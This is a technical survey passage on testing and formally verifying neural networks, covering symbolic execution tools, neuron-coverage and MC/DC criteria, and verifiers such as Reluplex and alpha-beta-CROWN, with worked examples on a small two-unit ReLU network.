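The simplest way to avoid examining every path is to study only the path that a known input takes. DeepCheck, which Gopinath and colleagues built on their translation, runs the branching program on an image and records which branch each unit takes. It then treats one or two pixels as symbols and keeps the rest at their original values. A solver searches for new values of those pixels that satisfy the same path condition but give a different label the highest score.

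The image network they tested has 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten units, and it classifies 92% of handwritten digits correctly. They took ten images, one of each digit, and tried changing each pixel in turn. Every image had at least one pixel that altered the label when changed alone, and the ten images had 126 such pixels in total. The image of a 7 had 47 and the image of a 3 had only one.

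The path's linear formula also helps find these pixels. A pixel's coefficient in the formula for the winning score shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. When Gopinath and colleagues ranked the pixels by coefficient times brightness, they reached the vulnerable pixel of the 3 in 21 attempts, compared with 346 when scanning the image from its top-left corner.

By construction, each altered image has the same activation pattern as the original. A tester who counts patterns would have marked that path as covered when the original image passed, and would have had no reason to test it again. In the two-unit network with the property y ≤ 1.5, for example, the points (0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0) follow the same path, but only the first satisfies the property.

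If the solver finds no attack, it has ruled out only attacks that change the chosen pixels while keeping the activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues claim too much when they say this proves that the network is robust to changes in those pixels. In the two-unit network, for example, both units are off at (−0.5, 0). If only x₁ varies, y is 0 and the property holds as long as both units stay off, but raising x₁ to 0.9 turns both units on and violates the property.

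They also applied DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using 30 words of each review. The network has one convolutional layer with 64 filters and one further layer, and its accuracy is 76%. In this network, the symbols stand for word embeddings, and the solver's answer usually matches no real word. The tool therefore substitutes the nearest words and runs the network again to check whether the label still changes. In one review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" changed the label from negative to positive. In other reviews, the embedding gap caused the label to revert to the original after the substitution.

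NeuroSPF, by Usman and colleagues, translates networks into Java so that an existing symbolic execution tool can analyse them. Its largest test network, an image classifier with 15 layers and 890,000 parameters, is much bigger than DeepCheck's, but they used it only to time the classification of 100 ordinary images. The original network took 0.1 seconds, the Java translation 4.2 seconds, and the translation run inside the symbolic execution tool 32 minutes. The symbolic experiment used a smaller digit classifier with ten layers and made a single pixel symbolic. In 54 seconds, the tool found that brightening this pixel from 0 to 218, on a scale up to 255, changed an 8 into a 9. Varying one pixel covers only one line through the 784-dimensional input space, so the size of the network a tool can load is a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour it can analyse.

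### Listing every feasible path

For very small networks, one can list all the feasible paths. Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, used dynamic symbolic execution, which discards a partial path as soon as its conditions contradict each other. For example, two units with sums wx and −wx cannot both be on, so the method skips every combination of later units that would follow from that case. In their tests, only about 1% of all combinations were feasible.

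The first network has 19 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. A run that generated all the combinations before checking any had not finished after five days. Checking for contradictions after each layer cut the time to five hours, or 50 minutes when run in parallel. For a second network, with 38 ReLUs, listing the feasible paths took 15 hours.

The list of feasible paths does not depend on the property, so it can be reused. Once Böing and colleagues had the list, they checked one property on every path in less than five and a half minutes. Two general-purpose solvers that worked on the whole network at once took 43 minutes and nearly six days to check the same property. Compared with the faster solver, the list would make up for its 15 hours of preparation after about 24 properties, assuming other properties take about as long to check.

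The 1% figure may not hold for other networks. In the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, as shown above, the feasible share is below one in 400 million. Even a tiny share of 2³⁰⁰ paths can be far too many to list.

Finding out why a combination is infeasible allows further pruning. Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024), in *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to extract a small set of conditions that already contradict each other. In a network of 20 units, finding that units 3 and 8 cannot both be on eliminates a quarter of all combinations.

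*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) introduced the Typed Affine Decision Structure, which stores the complete result as a decision tree. Each internal node tests a linear inequality on the inputs, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the output. To evaluate the tree, one follows the tests from the root to a leaf and applies the formula there. The tree gives the same output as the network for every possible input, whereas many other methods of explaining networks only approximate the network.

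*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) gives the example |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between two numbers. A network can compute it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with two units and four combinations of active and inactive units. The tree tests only whether x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and has two leaves, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. In a larger example by Schlüter and Nolte, a network has two inputs and seven ReLUs in two layers, which gives 128 combinations. After they remove infeasible paths, the tree has 13 leaves. Proving a property of this network for all pairs of real numbers therefore requires checking 13 linear formulas.

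Schlüter and Nolte do not expect complete trees to work for networks of practical interest, which mostly have at least 100 units. They propose partial trees, in which the user expands only the paths that matter for the task. An unfinished leaf stores a linear formula for the layers processed so far and a pointer to the next statement of the program. The user can expand it later, but until then a proof over the finished leaves covers only the inputs that reach them.

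### Rules that cover many patterns

Another option is to leave most units unspecified. A condition on a few units, such as "units 2 and 5 are on and unit 9 is off", holds for many activation patterns. A single proof that every input meeting the condition gets the same label covers all of those patterns. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for rules linking such conditions to outputs. It runs the network on a set of examples, records which units in one layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each branch of the tree is a candidate rule. The examples only suggest the rule, so a separate verifier must try to prove it.

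The digit classifier has two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. One rule fixes the state of 15 of the 32 units and predicts the label 2. It matched 917 training images, all of which the network correctly labelled 2. Of the new images that met the rule, 95% were twos that the network labelled correctly. The verifier proved that no input in the region it examined would score higher as a 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 than as a 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The attempt took 20 minutes in total.

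For the label 5, the verifier completely proved a rule that matched 4,332 training images, taking 15 seconds. The rule refers to the ten-unit layer, which appears to produce the scores for the ten labels. A rule that requires a high score for 5 and low scores for most other labels comes close to assuming its conclusion. The proof also covers only the smallest box containing the matching training images, not every image that meets the rule.

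When Prophecy fails to prove a rule over a region, it narrows the region and tries again. The final attempt covers a single training image, for which the proof is guaranteed to succeed. A report that Prophecy has "proved" a rule is therefore informative only if it gives the region.

The tool can also extract rules from much larger networks, but it cannot prove anything about them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman recorded 263,168 values per image inside CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and extracted rules for when it would correctly tell cars from trucks. They consider the results promising, but their test figures suggest that the main rule for correct answers does not help predict whether CLIP will classify a new image correctly. Their precision and recall imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or 67%. Among the 103 test images that matched the rule,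 CLIP classified 69 correctly, which is also 67%.

### Smooth activations and attention

All of this requires the network to be linear along each path. Many networks use smooth activation functions, which curve instead of bending at one point, so no finite list of linear formulas reproduces them exactly. One can still run the code symbolically, but it again has a single path with a complicated formula. Researchers can enclose a smooth function between straight lines, but then they are analyzing an approximation instead of listing the network's own paths.

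The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind current language models, add a further difficulty. For each token, an attention layer computes a score against every token in the text, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses them to mix information from different tokens. Softmax is smooth and nonlinear because it contains exponentials. The scores are also nonlinear, because each is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

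Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, nevertheless found a way to search for failures in small transformers. Concolic testing runs a program on a real input while recording the conditions along its path, reverses one of those conditions, and asks a solver for an input that satisfies the result. It then runs the program on that input and repeats the process. In one of their toy examples, the input contains a single symbol v, and reversing a condition gives

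6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3

This simplifies to v² < 1. The condition is quadratic, even though the example has only one layer and two tokens.

The conditions come from comparisons in the loop that finds the largest score. Programmers usually subtract this score from all the others before applying the exponentials, to avoid numbers too large for the computer. The subtraction makes no mathematical difference to the weights, so these branches are specific to one way of writing softmax. Code that found the maximum without branching would compute the same function with none of them. For the exponentials, the method substitutes the values from the current run, so its formulas are only approximately right. Hong and colleagues run the original model on each proposed input to confirm that the label changes.

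The tests covered three transformers with 108,000 to 397,000 parameters and two conventional image networks with 11 and 15 million. For each network, the solver could alter one of the 3,072 input numbers in each of 100 images, with a limit of 15 minutes per image. It changed the label in 300 of the 500 cases, compared with 75 for a search that only observed the network's outputs. On one of the transformers, putting random values in the position the method had selected changed the label at most 5% of the time, so solving for the value contributed much more than choosing the position.

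These are good results for finding failures, but they do not establish coverage. In the other 200 cases, the method ran out of time or options without showing that no failure exists. Because it approximates softmax, even exhausting the list of branches would not prove that no failure exists.

### Paths without a programmer's intention

A programmer who writes "if x > 5" has decided that numbers above 5 need different treatment. A test on each branch checks each case the programmer distinguished. If the test for x = 7 passes, that is some evidence that the code also works for x = 8, since the programmer meant one rule to handle both.

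Training, rather than a designer, determines where the units of a network switch, and it puts the boundaries wherever they help reduce errors on the examples. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman list this "lack of intent" among the reasons for concern about networks in critical uses, and contrast networks with traditional safety-critical software, which engineers usually design from written requirements.

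Two inputs on the same path may therefore have little in common that matters to a user, as DeepCheck's altered digits show. A network may also apply the same formula on different paths. In the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 follow different paths, but the network computes y = x on both. Covering a new path in a network is thus weaker evidence than covering a new branch of a program.

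If a solver proves the property on every feasible path, the property holds for the whole input set, even though no programmer designed those paths. The lack of design matters when a tester tries some paths and draws conclusions about the rest. A million test inputs reach at most a million activation patterns, and success on one pattern gives little reason to expect success on another.

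## Neuron coverage and other test measures

Safety standards for conventional software often require a certain level of code coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality, which means the tests must run every statement at least once. This requirement is almost meaningless for a neural network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and those inputs executed all of the code every time. They proposed measuring coverage by counting the network's units instead of lines of code.

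### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. A unit counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses:

neuron coverage = (units with output above t on at least one test) / (all units)

The two-unit network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. At the point (0.9, 0), both units output 0.9. This single test achieves 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of t = 0 but 0% with t = 1, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without the threshold.

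Pei and colleagues used a threshold of t = 0.75, after rescaling the outputs of layers whose ranges differed. At that threshold, their ten random inputs covered between 26% and 33% of the units in three classifiers of digits, and at most 1.5% in three large classifiers of photographs. All 10,000 digit test images together covered 58% of the units in one digit classifier and 84% in another. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between test sets that have the same code coverage.

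Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.9. Three more tests are enough to exercise all four activation patterns of the two-unit network:

| Test | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | on | on | 1.8 |
| (0, 0.9) | on | off | 0.9 |
| (0, −0.9) | off | on | 0.9 |
| (−0.9, 0) | off | off | 0 |

Every test passes, and the tests cover every activation pattern. But at (1, 0) the output is 2, which violates the property. This point has the same activation pattern as (0.9, 0), which passed. Violations fill about 2.6% of the square.

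### Finer measures

A unit that outputs 0.01 and one that outputs 50 both count as activated at t = 0. Ma and colleagues wanted to tell them apart, so they recorded the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data and defined several measures from these ranges:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides each unit's range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach.
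- *Neuron boundary coverage* looks outside the range. Each unit has two regions to reach, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the region above the highest.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of units that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. A related measure counts the different combinations of top-k units.

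Suppose the training data for the two-unit network were the four tests in the table, so that each unit's range runs from 0 to 0.9. With three sections per unit, those tests reach the lowest and highest sections but miss the middle one, for a score of 67%. Adding (0.45, 0) raises the score to 100%. Adding (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) raises each unit's maximum output to 1, which gives full strong activation coverage. Boundary coverage stays at 50% because a ReLU cannot output less than 0. All seven tests satisfy y ≤ 1.9, although the network violates this bound on other inputs.

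Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets to see whether the measures change when tests include inputs that cause failures. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 units, adding images from one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and the number of top-1 combinations from 787 to 1,395. They took such increases as a sign that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to find defects.

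Adding the attack images also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000, which weakens the comparison. Ma and colleagues compared the enlarged sets only with the original, not with an equally large set of ordinary images. Some of the measures come close to just counting test images. On the two photograph classifiers, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 different top-1 combinations. With k = 10,000 sections per unit, those 5,000 images could reach at most half of a unit's sections, because each image lands in at most one.

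Not every attack raised every score. Ma and colleagues call the Carlini–Wagner attack arguably the most effective of the four they used, but adding 10,000 images made with it to fool the network left LeNet-4's strong activation coverage at 13.5%, the same as for the ordinary test set alone.

### A criterion from aviation software

For the most critical aircraft software, industry guidance uses modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a decision that depends on three conditions:

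(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4

The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests can do this:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in the condition on b, and tests 1 and 4 only in the condition on c. The decision changes between the two tests in each pair.

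Sun, Huang and colleagues treat each unit in a network as a decision and the units in the previous layer as its conditions. Their sign-sign coverage applies to every pair of units in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair if both of its units switch between on and off while all other units in the earlier layer keep their states. Three further criteria replace the switch in one or both units with a large change in value.

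The previous section added a third unit, which is on when y > 1, to the example network. From the test (0.9, 0) to the test (0, −0.9), unit 1 switches off, unit 2 stays on, and unit 3 switches off because y falls from 1.8 to 0.9. From (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9), unit 2 switches off, unit 1 stays on, and unit 3 again switches off. These three tests therefore give 100% sign-sign coverage, but they too miss the violation of y ≤ 1.9.

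The network version of MC/DC is also less informative than the original because a unit that stays on can still change its output a great deal, whereas a condition that stays true has not changed. Between (0.3, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.6), unit 1 switches off, unit 2 stays on and unit 3 switches on, so the two inputs count as showing the effect of unit 1 on unit 3. But unit 1's output falls from 0.1 to 0, which can only lower y, and unit 3 switches on because unit 2's output rises from 0.5 to 1.1.

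Sun, Huang and colleagues generated tests for ten digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate. They reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. They suggest that high coverage with a low share of adversarial examples indicates a robust network. But that share is measured only over the tests their algorithm generated, so it does not estimate how often the network fails in use.

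### Generating tests to raise a score

DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that they all classify alike and changes it in small steps. Each step is meant to lower one network's score for the original class, keep the other networks' scores high, and raise the output of a unit that no test has yet activated. The search on that input ends when the networks disagree, since at least one must then be wrong. In one case, slightly darkening a road image made a driving network steer into the guardrail instead of turning left. No human has to label the new images, but the method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

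DeepConcolic, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, works with a single network. It alternates between running tests and solving constraints, like the transformer method in the previous section, but it chooses its constraints to raise a coverage score. For neuron coverage, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the existing tests. Among the units that no test has switched on, pick the one that came closest, and the test on which it did so.
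2. Write linear constraints that switch this unit on and keep every unit in earlier layers in the state it had on that test.
3. Ask a linear-programming solver for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest change to the test.
4. Keep the new input if it is close enough to an image whose label is known, and repeat.

Finally, an oracle compares the network's label for each test with its label for the nearest known image, and classifies the test as an adversarial example if the labels differ.

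Suppose the search on the two-unit network starts at (−0.5, 0.3), where the sums z₁ and z₂ are −0.2 and −0.8. Unit 1 is closer to switching on. If the solver requires a sum of at least 0.02, the smallest change adds 0.11 to both inputs and gives (−0.39, 0.41). For unit 2, the solver starts from the same point and finds (−0.09, −0.11). Neuron coverage is then 100%, but y is only 0.02 at both new points. Small changes do not lead towards large values of y, although they suit a search for adversarial examples near a labelled image.

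On a digit classifier, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore, though DeepXplore finished within seconds. The number of failures depended heavily on how Sun, Wu and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image. On digits, 13.9% of the tests for neuron coverage were adversarial when they used the largest change to any pixel, compared with 0.5% when they counted changed pixels, although DeepConcolic reached similar coverage both ways.

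### Whether coverage tracks failures

Tools like these search for failures and raise coverage at the same time, so their success does not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection. The criteria divide a network's behaviour into small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout these regions, while natural images were sparse. A search designed to fool the network would then find failures whether or not it also tried to cover new regions.

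Starting from 2,000 digit images, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without the term that rewards activating new units, and did this three times. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point, but with it the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements between networks. They considered this worthwhile because the disagreements were more diverse, meaning that the altered images lay 7% to 30% further from the originals. But in this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken a whole image, so a greater distance meant a bigger change in brightness, which is poor evidence that the failures had different causes.

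Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested more directly whether increasing neuron coverage improves tests. They took existing attack algorithms, which already find failures well, and added a term that pushes the search towards higher coverage. Higher coverage went with fewer defects found, less natural images and outputs skewed towards particular classes. They recommend that test generators aim for defects, naturalness and balanced outputs together.

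Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether tests that raise coverage also help improve a network. They generated tests with DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage measures to guide changes to randomly chosen inputs, and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise in step with coverage. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that uses the network's gradients, rather than coverage, to find inputs that cause mistakes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported the result stated in its title.

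These results are evidence against using coverage as a target, but they leave open whether a better measure exists. Researchers continue to propose and debate new measures. At a software engineering conference in April 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues presented *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of a layer-by-layer criterion that accounts for the distribution of unit outputs.

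The case is weaker still for language models. The networks that Pei, Ma and Sun tested classify images, steer cars or detect malware. A language model runs once for every token it produces, so under the same definitions a 500-token response would contribute 500 sets of activations, and neuron coverage might come close to its maximum after a few conversations. It would also ignore the order in which units were active, even though reordering the words of a harmless response can make it harmful. Anyone reporting such a score for a language model would need separate evidence that it tracks harmful responses.

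### Uses for a coverage score

Defenders of these measures mostly recommend them for creating and choosing tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* says that using them to select which inputs to keep and alter further helps a search explore more of the input space. A result from Pei and colleagues gives this some support. They found that, on average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of the roughly 84 units active in each, while images of different digits shared 46. An input that activates new units is therefore likely to differ from earlier ones in a way the network detects. A team that can afford to label only a thousand of its million images could avoid some near-duplicates by choosing images that activate new units.

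A low score can also reveal a gap in the test set. If no test switches on a certain unit, either no valid input can do so or the test set lacks some kind of input, and a tester can investigate which. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary test images mostly keep units within the ranges seen in training, which matters if the system will meet unusual conditions. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports several of these measures side by side. Comparisons between test sets are fair only if the network, the threshold and the number of tests are the same.

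Gaps in a test set are easier to interpret when the coverage measure does not depend on the network's structure. For a driving system, a tester might list combinations of weather, light and road type and check that the tests include each one. If no test shows rain at night, the team knows which images to collect. They could not work that out from learning that unit 212 never exceeded 0.75. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that using such measures together with structural ones gives more assurance.

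A coverage score is still not a suitable condition for release. A rule requiring 95% neuron coverage would reward developers for finding inputs that switch units on easily, as (0.9, 0) does in the two-unit network. The score also does not measure how often the network will fail. Tests drawn at random from the inputs in use can bound that frequency, but tests picked to raise coverage are not a random sample.

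## Proving a property for every input in a bounded region

Three tests in the previous section were enough for full sign-sign coverage of the example network, but they missed the violation of y ≤ 1.9 at (1, 0). A verifier reasons about the whole square of inputs at once, and it can often do so without visiting every path. Take the two-unit network again, with both inputs between −1 and 1:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

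Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5, which is true because y never exceeds 2. Checking each of the four paths would prove it, but a network with 300 units has far too many paths to check this way. A verifier can instead give a solver the whole network as one problem, with every ReLU described exactly. It can also replace the ReLUs with simpler approximations and return to the exact description only where the approximations are too crude to settle whether the property holds.

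### Exact encodings

Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017 and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving problems with linear constraints. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, z for the weighted sum and v for the output, and at first ignores the requirement that v = ReLU(z). In a search for a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, simplex might set both inputs to 0 and both units' outputs to 1.3, so that y = 2.6. These values satisfy all the linear constraints but violate v = ReLU(z), because both weighted sums are 0 and both units' outputs should therefore be 0.

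Reluplex then repairs one unit at a time. Moving the input to (0.65, 0.65) raises z₁ to 1.3, which repairs the first unit and leaves z₂ at 0. To repair both units while keeping these outputs, x₁ would have to be 1.3, which is outside the square. If a unit keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the unit is on (z ≥ 0 and v = z) and a case where it is off (z ≤ 0 and v = 0). Once every unit has a fixed state, only linear constraints remain, so the method always reaches an answer. It saves work when it can reach one without splitting most of the units. Marabou, its 2019 successor, also handles other piecewise-linear activation functions and can divide the cases among several processors.

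A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with an extra variable d for each unit, which must be either 0 or 1. In the two-unit network each sum lies between −2 and 2, and four inequalities per unit are enough:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ 2d, v ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

With d = 1 these inequalities force v = z, and with d = 0 they force v = 0 and z ≤ 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then find the largest possible y, which is 2, and this proves the property. For a sum between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the last two inequalities become v ≤ ud and v ≤ z − l(1 − d), so this encoding needs limits on every sum before the solver starts.

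### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a given counterexample is quick, but a fast method that always found one, or showed that none exists, would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems. Most researchers believe no such methods exist.

One of those problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. A clause might be "a or b or not c". A network can encode this by representing true as 1 and false as 0 and giving each clause its own unit. The unit for the example clause computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly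 0 or 1. A verifier that searches for an input where all these outputs are 0 is therefore searching for values that make every clause true.

Edoardo Manino built a benchmark on this principle for the field's annual competition, with 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable lists of clauses over up to 100 variables. A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools still settled all 100 problems in 2025, while two others settled 59 and 44. If the common belief about NP-complete problems is right, no method can be fast on every network, but that doesn't determine how long any particular network will take.

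The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter takes a network and a property and produces a second network with identical outputs, on which the property is harder to prove. It rewrites units that never switch inside the input set. For example, suppose a sum z always lies between 0 and 2, so its unit is always on and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1 also equals z, but it contains two units that switch at z = 1, so a verifier now has two uncertain units where it had none.

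### Bounding the output with intervals

Interval analysis tracks only the range of each quantity. It covers a region with less computation than any other method, little more than running the network twice. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4.

The upper bound of 4 is sound but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. For y to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2 for the same input, but z₁ = 2 only at (1, 1), where z₂ = 0. Interval analysis misses this constraint because it bounds z₁ and z₂ separately.

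### Bounding the output with straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU runs flat from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (2, 2). The straight line between its two endpoints lies on or above the graph everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1

The same line follows from the mixed-integer program if d can take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the inequalities v ≤ 2d and v ≤ z + 2(1 − d) eliminates d and leaves 2v ≤ z + 2.

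Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (0.5z₁ + 1) + (0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. Interval bounds cannot capture this kind of relationship. The new bound is still above 2.5 because the relaxation allows outputs that are too high. At the point (1, 0), for example, each unit outputs 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5.

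### Splitting only where the bound is too loose

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases, bounds each case, and divides further only where the bound does not settle it. A natural division is whether a particular unit is on or off, because a unit with a known state needs no relaxation. Splitting on unit 1 first gives the following proof:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | split on unit 1 |
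| Unit 1 off | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| Unit 1 on | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3 | split on unit 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |
| Both units on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |

Three proved cases replace four paths, because the case "unit 1 off" covers both states of unit 2. The reduction is small here, but it grows quickly with the size of the network. In a network with 300 units, a bound that proves a case after 20 splits covers all 2²⁸⁰ combinations of states of the other 280 units.

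If the property is false, no bound can prove it for the case that contains the violation. If the property is y ≤ 1.9, for example, a linear-programming solver applied to the last case in the table finds a point such as (1, 0), where y = 2. Most tools run a quick attack before attempting a proof, because a counterexample makes the proof unnecessary.

Branch and bound on the units is complete for ReLU networks if the bounding step enforces the conditions that define each case. At worst, it fixes every unit as active or inactive, and the network is then linear in each remaining subproblem.

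A verifier can also split the input set, for example by cutting the square into four horizontal strips, each 0.5 high, and applying plain intervals to each one. In the strip where x₂ runs from c to c + 0.5, z₁ is at most 1.5 + c and z₂ is at most 1 − c, so y is at most 2.5 and the property holds. Proving y ≤ 2.1 this way takes 20 strips. No finite number of strips is enough to prove y ≤ 2, because the bound in a strip of height h is 2 + h, but the three cases in the table above do prove it. Splitting inputs can still work well when the network has only a few, as in ACAS Xu. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

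### Bounds through many layers

With more layers, a verifier can work backwards from the output. CROWN, the method behind several leading tools, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line that bounds it, writes the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats until only the inputs remain. The verifier then finds the largest value of this linear formula over the box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

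Add the third unit from earlier sections, v₃ = ReLU(y − 1). The bounds so far place y between 0 and 3, so the new sum y − 1 lies between −1 and 2. The line between the endpoints of that range is two thirds of (y − 1) + 1, or simply ⅔y. Working backwards gives

v₃ ≤ ⅔y ≤ ⅔(x₁ + 2) ≤ 2

Intervals alone would give v₃ ≤ 3, but the true maximum is 1. Both methods start from an overestimate of y and pass the error on. Loose bounds in early layers also loosen the lines in later layers, which is one reason depth makes verification harder.

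For a unit that switches within its range, the endpoints fix the upper line, but the lower line can be any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1, since all of these stay on or below ReLU(z). In the two-unit network, slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only y ≥ −2. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so the tool alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes (the "alpha" in its name) by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

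The "beta" refers to multipliers that bring the conditions of a case into the bound. Suppose both units are off, so the sums z₁ and z₂ are at most 0. The box alone gives only x₁ ≤ 1, but x₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so x₁ ≤ 0. If a later layer uses x₁, this tighter bound can settle a case that would otherwise have to be split again. The tool searches for the multipliers (here 0.5 and 0.5) automatically and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also combine its bounds with a mixed-integer program, which benefits from tighter limits l and u.

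The same approach works for smooth activation functions and attention if the tool can bound them above and below with linear functions. Splitting a curved function's input range only makes each piece closer to linear, whereas fixing a ReLU's state makes it exactly linear.

### What intervals cannot prove

Interval bounds take little compute, but training cannot always produce a network for which they are enough. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no such network exists even for some very simple tasks.

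Consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative at the outer points and positive in the middle. A small network does this perfectly:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This equals 1 − |x|, so the sign is correct at every distance below 1 from each of the three points. Now let x range from −r to r. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and r, so interval analysis puts f between 1 − 2r and 1. It can prove that f is positive only if r is below 0.5, although f is positive for every r below 1. The lower bound is too low because interval analysis bounds each ReLU output separately and allows both to equal r, but no input makes both positive.

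Mirman and colleagues show that no ReLU network completely avoids this problem. If a ReLU network of any depth or shape classifies such a set of three points, there is a true claim about a neighbourhood of one of the points that interval analysis cannot prove.

A more practical limit has been proved for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the required outputs alternate between −1 and +1. If the sign must be provably correct within a distance r of each point, no such network can meet this requirement for ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 9 points are too many for r = 0.5, and 25 are too many for r = 0.1. Networks that are actually robust on these points exist in every case.

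Interval analysis overestimates the slope because the network has to keep changing direction. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 and must then fall with slope −1. Adding a unit with slope −2 turns it downwards, and adding another with slope +2 turns it upwards again. After ten such turns the true slope is still 1 or −1, because the contributions cancel, but interval analysis ignores their signs and adds their sizes to get 21. Units can also face the other way and switch off as x grows, but the proof shows that the excess still accumulates at one end of the row of turns or the other.

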